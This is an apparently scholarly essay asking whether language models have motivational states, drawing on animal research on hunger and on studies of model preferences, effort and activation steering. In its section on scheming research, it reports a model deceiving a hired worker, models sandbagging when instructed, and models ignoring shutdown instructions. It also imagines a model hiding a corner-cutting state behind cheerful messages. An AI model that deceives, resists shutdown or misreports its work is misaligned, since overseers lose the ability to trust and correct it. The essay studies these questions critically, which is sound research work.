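No set of values can fit preferences that consistently form a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time, and larger models were generally more coherent. When the largest models answered in their own words, on questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

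The values fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied some disturbing preferences, such as trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and that developers need to examine and control them.

A stable ranking isn't a motivational state in itself, because it can stay the same whatever else changes. It could still direct a model's behaviour, but choosing between two letters on a form takes hardly any effort. Miller's brain-damaged rats showed that a measure that requires little effort from an animal can disagree with one that makes it work.

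### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They used each model's choices to fit separate rankings of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and government policies. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case.

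The models then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which outcome went with which. They compared each pair in both orders to prevent a bias towards whichever came first.

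This design keeps the task the same and changes only the promised outcome, which avoids the main problem with the motivation ratings. It also uses each model's own ranking instead of the researchers' opinion of what the model should want.

| First version compared with second | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
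| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging improved it in 25. Urging also made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays about 17 words longer. For preferred outcomes, the upper end of the interval for the average advantage is 3.6 points over an even split. Urging produced an advantage of 26.8 points, so any overall effect of preferred outcomes is probably less than a seventh as large. The results for single tasks are less precise. The interval for grant summaries, for example, runs up to 58.3%, which is 8.3 points over an even split.

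Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations for the lack of an effect. The models could write better, since they did so when urged. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, the models wrote no better than in a competition with no stated outcome.

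The researchers used writing tasks because these left room for improvement. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes the same research, a strongly worded appeal for effort did not improve the models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. If models already do their best on such tests, the tests can't show whether a reward would make them try harder.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did make the work worse in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This is a reasonable answer, though a model could doubt the competition without writing that it did. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay topic, which may have discouraged them from considering the sponsor. But harmful outcomes still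 affected the work, so the instruction can't have made the models ignore every outcome.

The harmful outcomes are a problem for the broader conclusion that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't predict its effort. They included research on weapons that target ethnic groups, which most models would presumably rank near the bottom. If so, ranking does predict effort in extreme cases. The post reports something similar for government policies, where models appeared to do worse work for some of the policies they ranked lowest. Zhou and Ackerman expected that developers had trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, and that training may explain the effect without any desire on the model's part. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that offering these models something they rank highly doesn't make them write better.

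Urging doesn't provide evidence of desire either, because it is an instruction to write well and models follow instructions. The experiment included it to show that the judges could detect better work.

Another difficulty is that the models only read about the reward. A rat that presses a bar for food has received food for pressing before, and it eats what it gets. None of the seven models had ever experienced a sponsor paying. The researchers did not run the same test on people, so we don't know how many human writers would produce a better translation if told it would save sixty pandas.

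*Do LLMs Have Desires?* recommends assuming that these models lack desires until there is evidence otherwise. That may be a sensible default for the models in the study. But Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the newest frontier models, and they acknowledge that preferences they didn't measure might motivate behaviour in other settings.

### When preferences do predict behaviour

Slama and colleagues found that preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour much better than others. They tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 organisations or other entities that could receive donations. The models compared every pair and also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two methods produced very similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. When the researchers asked for alphabetical order instead, the models gave it almost perfectly, and it was unrelated to their preferences.

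In separate sessions, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to. The resulting rankings correlated almost perfectly with the models' preferences (0.94 to 0.98), so the preferences weren't a product of a single conversation. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same opinion without wanting any entity to receive money.

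Although nobody asked them to, all five models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A preference could cause this, but so could training to avoid endorsing controversial groups. A model trained this way may both rank such a group low and decline to discuss giving it money.

Slama and colleagues looked for differences in effort by telling the models that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for one of the entities. The questions were the same for every entity, as the writing tasks were in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

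Of five models, two answered more accurately for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The positive effects were small. One of the models with a positive correlation got 88.9% right for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlations could still be high because each entity's score came from 9,427 questions, enough to detect small differences.

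The researchers found no clear effect on harder tasks that required several steps and tool use. They tested only ten entities per model on these tasks, however, and warn that the tests could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may hide the influence of their preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations with little effect on behaviour. An experimenter could test these explanations by comparing checkpoints of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If the training hides the preferences' influence, that influence should be greater in checkpoints with less helpfulness training, whereas weak associations should have little influence at any checkpoint.

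Models' choices in games also differ from their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where planning for later rounds couldn't explain a difference. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model won for itself. Mismatches in what its partner received or in the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

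### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals, has repeated mistakes from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. But nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim's signs.

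Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in much of the research on scheming, which they say uses anecdotes, lacks controls, has unclear theories and exaggerates its conclusions. GPT-4 is widely said to have hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring service and done the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model can follow such an instruction, but not that it would underperform without being told to.

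Some experiments give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down. When the model sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction, observers may infer that it wants to survive. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues propose setting up the same conflict in a harmless story, for instance about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model switches between the instructions just as often, a wish to survive isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

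One of the researchers whose experiments they criticised replied publicly and accepted much of this. He agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to do something, but argued that a single demonstration can be enough to show that a model is capable of a sophisticated act, and that one violation is enough to show that a model has broken a rule. These are fair exceptions, but neither supports a claim about motivation, which concerns what a model tends to do. A single run in which a model writes that it is eager to continue is little better as evidence of motivation than a chimpanzee's signing "water bird" was as evidence of language.

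The critics and the researcher who replied also differ over whose goals an experiment reveals. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is weak evidence of what the actor wants. The researcher accepted the comparison but argued that a character can have beliefs and desires even if the underlying model doesn't. He or she considered the default assistant the most important character because it is the one people usually meet. On this view, the five models in the motivation study described the assistant's motivation. Zhou and Ackerman's comparison of "world-class" and "skilled" writers shows how easily a description of the character can change the model's work. Researchers should therefore test a result from one character on others before applying it to the model as a whole.

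### Changing what happens inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can intervene inside it more precisely than Dethier could inside a fly. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and change during the run.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict how much a model valued an outcome from its activations as it processed the description. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as values fitted directly to those choices. The activations therefore contain information about how the model ranks outcomes. It is less clear whether the model uses that information, because the probe might be detecting something related, such as the number of lives at stake.

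To find out, researchers have to change the activations. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, did this with models playing games in which one player divides a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits. The researchers described the choices with an equation from economics in which, for a player who receives more than the other,

value = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

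Here β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Suppose a player with a β of 0.6 is dividing $10 with someone else. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to the player, while an equal split is worth 5, so the player shares. If β were 0.4, keeping everything would be worth 6, so the player would keep it all. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models disliked inequality more than human participants in similar experiments did.

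The researchers then added control vectors, which are learned patterns of numbers, to the models' activations. These shifted the models' choices away from equal splits and towards higher payoffs. Rewording the game to hide its social context had a similar effect. Unlike a prefix about money, a control vector can shift the choice without changing the prompt, so the shift can't be a response to a hint in the text.

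Activating certain neurons made fruit flies go through the motions of a meal, apparently without hunger. A control vector might likewise change a model's answers in one kind of game without affecting its behaviour elsewhere, or it might act like an instruction to play a selfish character. Mazeika and colleagues changed preferences more permanently, by training a model to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios, which suggests that it wasn't confined to the trained answers. They did not show that the new preferences made the model work harder for anything.

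Researchers could combine these methods to study motivation. They could look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes a model's high-effort runs from its low-effort runs on the same task, then add that pattern to the model's activations during other tasks. If the pattern acts like motivation, the model should write better essays, persist longer at tedious work and choose demanding tasks more often. Adding a random pattern of the same strength should have none of these effects. The researchers could also suppress the pattern while urging the model to do its best. If urging still improved the work as much as it does without the suppression, its effect would have to come from something other than this pattern.

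## Is it anthropomorphic to call the state hunger?

Suppose a fly has passed every test. It becomes more willing to drink sugar water with each hour since its last meal, several measures give consistent results, and activating certain neurons makes it eat when it is full. One critic may still doubt that a single state connects these results. Another may accept the state but object to calling it "hunger", a word people learned from their own lives. More experiments could satisfy the first critic, but the second is worried that the word misleads people about what the experiments found.

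Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. Such an attribution can be correct, so calling the word "hunger" anthropomorphic doesn't settle whether it applies. People accept the word "stomach" for mice as well as humans because anatomists have looked inside mice and found stomachs.

### From one's own mind to the animal's

The naturalist George Romanes, in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), explained how people come to attribute mental states to animals. Each of us directly knows only our own thoughts and feelings and the actions that go with them. When we see an animal act in a similar way, we infer that it has a similar state. Servais (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions*, calls this a double inference because it goes from the animal's behaviour to the observer's own mind and then back to the animal.

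Romanes accepted that the inference gets weaker the less a creature resembles the observer, and that we can't tell whether very simple animals have minds. But he thought that anyone who rejects the inference on principle must also reject it for other people, whose feelings are just as hidden as a dog's.

He took variable responses, and especially learning from experience, as signs of mind, but he admitted that this test could give the wrong answer. He wrote that the nerves of the stomach adapt its movements to experience so well that if the stomach were an animal, we might think it dimly intelligent.

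To illustrate the danger, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, imagined a chronometer, a precise timepiece driven by a spring, trying to work out what goes on inside other timepieces. It knows only its own mechanism, so it explains every moving hand by a spring and a balance wheel. It is right about other chronometers but wrong about a kitchen clock, which runs on falling weights and a pendulum.

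In Morgan's analogy, the chronometer can open the other clocks, just as anatomists can dissect animals. It finds cog-wheels in the kitchen clock, but so much else is different that it won't say what the clock's inner life is like. Morgan thought that the brains of other vertebrates were similar enough to ours to support cautious inferences, but that insects' nervous systems were not. He restricted his book to the mental states of the higher vertebrates, although he was convinced that ants and bees profit from experience.

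Morgan also proposed the rule now known as Morgan's Canon, which favours explaining behaviour by lower mental faculties rather than higher ones. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, suggests that it may be the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology. Morgan added in a later edition that the rule doesn't exclude a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. According to Radick (2000), observers since Morgan have explained clever behaviour by trial and error or imitation whenever they could, and have presumed that animals lack reason until someone shows otherwise.

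Under Morgan's Canon, an observer shouldn't say that a squirrel burying nuts is planning for winter if an inherited tendency to bury nuts would explain the behaviour. Hunger is low on any scale of mental faculties, so the Canon gives less reason to avoid attributing it to an animal. The Canon also ranks mental explanations only against one another, so it can't be used to decide whether a fly's feeding needs a mental explanation at all.

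### Motives in moving triangles

People attribute motives on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Two took the shapes for birds, and most of the others took them for people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual story as one of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

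The students were partly right to see a plan in the movements, since Heider and Simmel had arranged them. But the triangles had no motives, so the students' impressions of anger or fear were false.

Freire and colleagues review one proposed explanation, which is that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator used to waste only a little time, while missing a real predator could be fatal. If missing a predator is 100 times as harmful as running from a bush, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. A tendency that evolved this way would help people survive but would often lead them to see a predator where there was only a bush.

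Servais describes an experiment in which undergraduates read stories about various mammals, including humans, whose behaviour suggested jealousy or deception. The students' willingness to describe the behaviour in those terms depended on the context in the story but not on the species. An observer who knows that an animal has missed a meal might likewise see hunger in almost anything it does near food.

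People also differ in how readily they attribute thoughts, emotions and intentions to robots, and *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) found that this was related to their belief in spirits in nature. If two people disagree about the same robot because of their beliefs about nature, we can't learn anything about the robot from their disagreement.

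*Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?* (Sueur, Forin-Wiart and Pelé, 2020) tried to measure how accurate such attributions are. French volunteers watched videos of a sparrow, a macaque and an elephant, each with an unconscious companion that later revived. They were asked whether the animal intended to save its companion, whether it knew the companion might die, and whether its species understands death. The more mental states the volunteers attributed, the less their answers matched current scientific knowledge, with a negative correlation of about 61%.

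This correlation is weaker evidence against intuition than it seems. Both scores came from the same answers, so if the researchers counted "no" as correct for most questions, anyone who often said "yes" would automatically score high on attribution and low on accuracy. Sueur and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists know very little about what animals believe about death, which makes it hard to judge which answers are correct.

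Intuition may be better when people get regular feedback. Sueur and colleagues found less naive anthropomorphism among people who had pets or worked with animals. Servais argues that people who deal with animals every day see the animals' moods directly instead of working them out by a double inference. She cites chimpanzee keepers who learn to recognise anxiety from slightly raised hair on the shoulders and a particular bobbing movement. Whether or not the keepers are making inferences, researchers can test their judgements by asking them to predict what each chimpanzee will do next.

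An untrained observer's impression is poor evidence because it would often be the same if the animal weren't hungry. Someone who sees hunger in both a fasted mouse and a triangle moving towards a dot is still right about the mouse. People would also see hunger in Jennings's imaginary dog-sized Amoeba, and they may be right, but their impression doesn't show whether the Amoeba is hungry.

### The case against the word

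The strongest criticism of the word "hunger" is that it can stop people from looking for an explanation. The entomologist John Kennedy argued in *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992) that scientists who had given up openly anthropomorphic explanations still used them without noticing. He thought the habit was partly inherited and partly learned in childhood, so nobody could lose it completely. Natural selection makes the problem worse because it produces animals that behave as if they had purposes, so it is easy to mistake what a behaviour achieves for what causes it. Eating restores a fly's energy reserves, but this doesn't mean anything in the fly represents the reserves or aims to restore them.

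Kennedy's research on aphids shows why he was suspicious of such explanations. The insects settled more readily on a leaf after a period of flight. Kennedy attributed this to the reflexes for flying and settling, which inhibited and then strengthened each other, whereas another observer might have said that a desire to settle had built up.

The psychologist Clive Wynne made a similar argument in 2007. He thought that a term from everyday psychology usually gives the behaviour a second name without explaining its cause. Wynne would keep such terms out of the explanation even if they had inspired good experiments, as supporters of anthropomorphism often say they do. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to test it in the laboratory, and the dream adds no evidence for the result.

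Fruit flies provide good evidence for both critics. Fasting changes their sugar-sensing and bitter-sensing neurons through different chemical signals. Anyone who accepted "the fly is hungry" as a complete explanation would have had no reason to look for two processes.

However, the researchers who discovered this also used the word "hunger", and it didn't prevent the discovery. Calling an animal hungry can also do more than rename its behaviour. If an observer calls a rat hungry because it has eaten a pellet, and predicts from this that it will press a bar and tolerate quinine in its food, the claim could turn out to be false. Kennedy and Wynne are right about cases where an observer uses "hungry" without making any such prediction.

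The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has a different objection, which he developed mainly for fear. A rat's brain contains circuits that detect threats and produce defensive responses such as freezing. LeDoux calls these "survival circuits", a term he also uses for the circuits for obtaining energy and nutrients. He proposes keeping words such as "fear" for conscious feelings and using other terms for the circuits. Otherwise, he argues, people will assume that a discovery about freezing is a discovery about feeling afraid. He calls this implication of conscious feeling "surplus meaning", a phrase he borrowed from MacCorquodale and Meehl.

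LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine have argued that research on anxiety drugs has been disappointing partly because making a rat less timid isn't the same as making a person feel less anxious. A drug company could make the same mistake with hunger. If a drug halves how much rats eat, the company might advertise that it reduces hunger, but people who take it might feel just as hungry and eat less because they feel sick.

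LeDoux's proposal would prevent this confusion, but it fits hunger less well than fear. In everyday speech, a person can be hungry without noticing, like Matthen's absorbed reader, so "hunger" already means more than a conscious feeling. New terms can also acquire surplus meaning, as "energy circuit" would if biologists began to write that a fly's energy circuit was demanding food. Writers could instead keep the word "hunger" and say each time whether they mean a functional state or a feeling. This is clumsier, and journalists will often leave out the qualification.

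### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists worried too much about anthropomorphism. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite error of refusing in advance to accept that people and animals share a characteristic when they may share it. A researcher could be wrong either to call a fasted chimpanzee hungry or to insist on another word for its state.

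De Waal also disputed that Morgan's Canon always favours the simpler explanation. He pointed out that if two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one cause than that evolution produced two. As Sueur and colleagues note, he and the zoologist Donald Griffin therefore considered anthropomorphism simpler in some cases than treating animals as machines.

Gordon Burghardt, who studies reptiles, proposed a method he calls critical anthropomorphism. A researcher imagines being in the animal's place, corrects the picture with what is known about the animal's senses, body and way of life, and treats the result as a prediction to test. Burghardt and Harry Greene studied newborn hognose snakes, which roll over and play dead when threatened. A person playing dead to escape would wait until the attacker looked away, so the snakes might do the same. They did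 take longer to recover when a person stared at them than when the person's eyes were averted.

The finding rests entirely on the experiment, as Wynne could point out, but a researcher who regarded playing dead as a simple reflex might never have thought to vary the direction of a person's gaze. Using Burghardt's method takes more knowledge of the animal than using the everyday word "hunger" does. An observer who imagines being a hungry blowfly has to remember that the fly tastes with its feet and that stretch receptors help to end its meal.

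### How far does common ancestry reach?

Rasmussen, in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin*, describes how shared descent became the main analogy for judging animals' minds after 1859. According to Sober, this argument works when two species inherit a trait from the same ancestor, because finding it in one then makes it more likely that the other has it too. Sober doesn't think this favours anthropomorphism in general, because attributing too much and attributing too little are both mistakes, and we need evidence to decide whether to attribute a trait.

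A simple calculation shows how the strength of the argument depends on distance. Suppose that a mechanism is either present or absent in a lineage, that it was equally likely to be present or absent in the common ancestor, and that it switches with probability *p* every 100 million years. If people have the mechanism, then

P(relative has it) = ½ + ½(1 − 2*p*)^*n*

where *n* is the time, in hundreds of millions of years, from people back to the common ancestor and forward again to the relative. Our lineage split from that of mice roughly 90 million years ago, so *n* is about 1.8. The split from flies was roughly 600 million years ago, so *n* is about 12.

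| Compared with people | Mechanism that changes fairly often (*p* = 0.10) | Mechanism that rarely changes (*p* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Fly | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Machine with no common ancestor | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Shared ancestry with humans is useful evidence for a mouse whether the mechanism changes often or rarely during evolution, but it is almost useless for a fly unless the mechanism rarely changes. Researchers can find out how often it changes only by examining many species.

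Research on the hormone leptin also directly supports the argument for mice. Mice that can't make leptin overeat severely, and so do the few people with the same defect. In 1999 doctors reported that leptin injections greatly reduced the appetite of a child with the defect. It is therefore reasonable to use one word for the functional state in both species. These findings are also some evidence that mice feel hungry, if the feeling is part of the mechanism they share with us, but the findings don't establish that the feeling is part of it.

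Flies and people share some of the chemistry that controls feeding. The peptide dNPF, which promotes food-seeking in flies, resembles neuropeptide Y, which makes rats eat. The similarity between satiety peptides in jellyfish and flies suggests that some of these signals are older than the split between flies and people. But a molecule's function can change over evolution, and a shared peptide doesn't show that the circuits around it are alike.

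Flies, like us, have to find food before they run out of energy, which is a reason to expect them to have some state that serves the same function as hunger. But that state may work very differently from our hunger. Morgan considered the more general argument that animals living in the same world need the same mental faculties. He replied that insects live in the same world as we do with very different bodies, so their minds could be just as different.

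The argument from common ancestry doesn't apply to machines. But their lack of shared ancestry with animals isn't evidence against their having the state, because the 0.50 in the table is only the starting assumption. Machines can resemble animals for other reasons. For example, Keramati and Gutkin based their artificial agent on theories of how bodies regulate themselves, so its drive resembles an animal's by design, and anyone can read the program to see how closely.

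### How firm is the human template?

The double inference assumes that the observer knows what hunger is like in people, but people also differ in how they experience it. *Interoceptive hunger, eating attitudes and beliefs* (Stevenson, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that 180 students, 147 of them women, completed shortly before a main meal. The students rated how strongly they experienced each of 43 sensations when hungry, including moods and sensations in the stomach, mouth and head.

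Factor analysis sorted the ratings into 11 dimensions. The strongest on average was a cold, empty feeling, followed by tiredness and irritability. Others included nausea, boredom and salivation, and two of the 11 were positive. The researchers then identified which dimensions each student rated as at least moderately strong, and found 82 different combinations.

The 180 students showed 82 different combinations of the 11 dimensions, or 4% of the 2,047 possible. Stevenson and colleagues concluded from this low percentage that people vary within narrow limits. But 180 students could have shown at most 180 combinations, or about 9%, so the 82 combinations are better evidence of variety than of agreement.

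About a month later, 107 of the students took the survey again. The average correlation between a student's first 43 answers and their second 43 was 0.66. This correlation would be high even if every student gave the same answers, with high ratings for an empty stomach and low ratings for rarer sensations, so it doesn't show that the differences between students last. The reliability of the separate dimensions is better evidence. It ranged from 0.31 for salivation to 0.75 for nausea, so students who felt more nausea than others when hungry mostly still did a month later.

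The survey asked what the students feel when they are hungry, so some of this stability may come from their ideas about hunger. Students with stronger beliefs about what causes hunger, such as low energy or the sight of food, also reported more kinds of hunger. Even so, people seem to differ in what they feel when hungry, so an observer who says that a fly feels the same thing would have to specify which people's feelings they mean.

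Matthen argues that hunger is a desire to eat and that no bodily sensation is part of it. A very hungry person may have stomach pangs, but someone who gets hungry at the usual lunchtime often has none. He thinks we recognise a pang as a hunger pang because we already want to eat. If he is right, the students' hunger could be the same even if the sensations that accompany it differ.

Matthen calls hunger a *sensory* desire because a system that monitors the body produces it directly, without reasoning. His dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that food restores its energy. It ignores the food when something distracts it, and waits if it has learned to. Matthen takes this as a sign that human hunger has the same structure as a more primitive state in animals.

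But his definition is narrower than a desire to eat. He thinks that boredom can also make people want to eat, and that they may mistake this for hunger. He defines real hunger as a feeling that comes from the hormonal signals of appetite, chiefly ghrelin, or from a drug with the same effect, though he allows that scientists may later identify some other signature. His current definition would exclude a machine with no hormones, and perhaps a fly, whose hormones differ from ours. Many of the students would probably disagree with him about boredom, since it was one of the 11 dimensions of what they called hunger.

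Other philosophers deny that hunger is a desire. Patrick Butlin argued in 2017 that it acts less directly, by changing how rewarding things are. He relied on research by Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson, who found that thirst didn't make rats favour an action that had earned sugar water unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The rats seemed to need to learn that sugar water was worth more when they were thirsty. Matthen replies that the disagreement is about what counts as deriving one desire from another.

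Both views are compatible with attributing hunger in a functional sense, because on either one a changeable condition makes the animal more likely to seek and eat food. People seem to agree more about this part of hunger than about how it feels, so it is the safer part of the human template to apply to a mouse or a fly.

### Machines that learned the words

A language model can write that it is hungry, tired of a task or eager to go on. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in such text, comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding, though its replies were much simpler. Freire and colleagues point out that people may see a mind in the text even when they know they are talking to a computer, but they don't conclude that every psychological description of a machine is mistaken.

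Human-like wording is weaker evidence of a motivational state in a language model than human-like behaviour is in an animal, because the model learned from text in which people describe their motives. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of being hungry. It then crosses a cold passage to reach food, which a hungry rat does 90% of the time and a sated rat 10% of the time. The probability that it is hungry rises to 50%. Now suppose a language model has a 10% chance of having a state that makes it persist with a task, and it writes "I'd love to keep going". It would write this 90% of the time with the state, but also 80% of the time without it, because that is what a helpful person would write. The probability that it has the state rises only to about 11%.

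Words can be good evidence of hunger in people because of how people learn them. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that when a child's stomach rumbles, a parent may say "you must be hungry", and the child then eats and enjoys the food. Learning the word this way would connect it to the child's own condition, though they know of no data that test this. A language model learns the word from the words that appear around it, not from being short of food.

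Developers can also change how a model describes itself. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies and describes phrases such as "I feel" and "I understand" as cues that can lead users to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. It notes that companies may have a commercial reason to include such cues, since they can increase engagement. A company could also train a model to deny having feelings. In either case the wording would mainly reflect the training, so both claims and denials of feelings are weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of research that relies on striking anecdotes applies to both.

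Learning from human text gives some reason to expect hunger-like variables inside a model. A model can continue a story about a starving sailor better if it tracks how long he has gone without food. It might therefore have an internal quantity that rises as the sailor misses meals, leads the model to write that he searches the ship, and falls when he eats. This quantity would represent the sailor's hunger. If it stopped affecting the model's behaviour as soon as the story ended, there would be no reason to attribute hunger to the model.

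The opposite worry is that a model could have a real motivational state unlike any that people have. Suppose that during a long programming task, each failed attempt changes a model's activations in a way that makes it check its work less and look for ways to finish sooner. Its messages might stay cheerful throughout, because it learned to write cheerful messages. A researcher who only read the messages would miss the state, and so might one who offered the model money or praise to see whether it worked harder, because both would be looking for a state that works the way it does in people.

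Researchers can look for such a state before naming it. Sober's test for a hidden variable works whatever the variable is called, and so do experiments that change a model's activations. Freire and colleagues similarly recommend describing AI systems with concepts based on how the systems are organised and what they can demonstrably do. In the programming example, a researcher could check whether the change carries over to an unrelated task, how long it lasts and what reverses it.

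Researchers can name a state after studying it, and the name should fit what they found. Sheng and colleagues called the counter in their artificial agent "frustration", which helps people remember that the agent becomes more likely to give up after hitting barriers. But a frustrated person may also become irritable and do worse at other things, whereas the counter affects only the agent's choice of goal.
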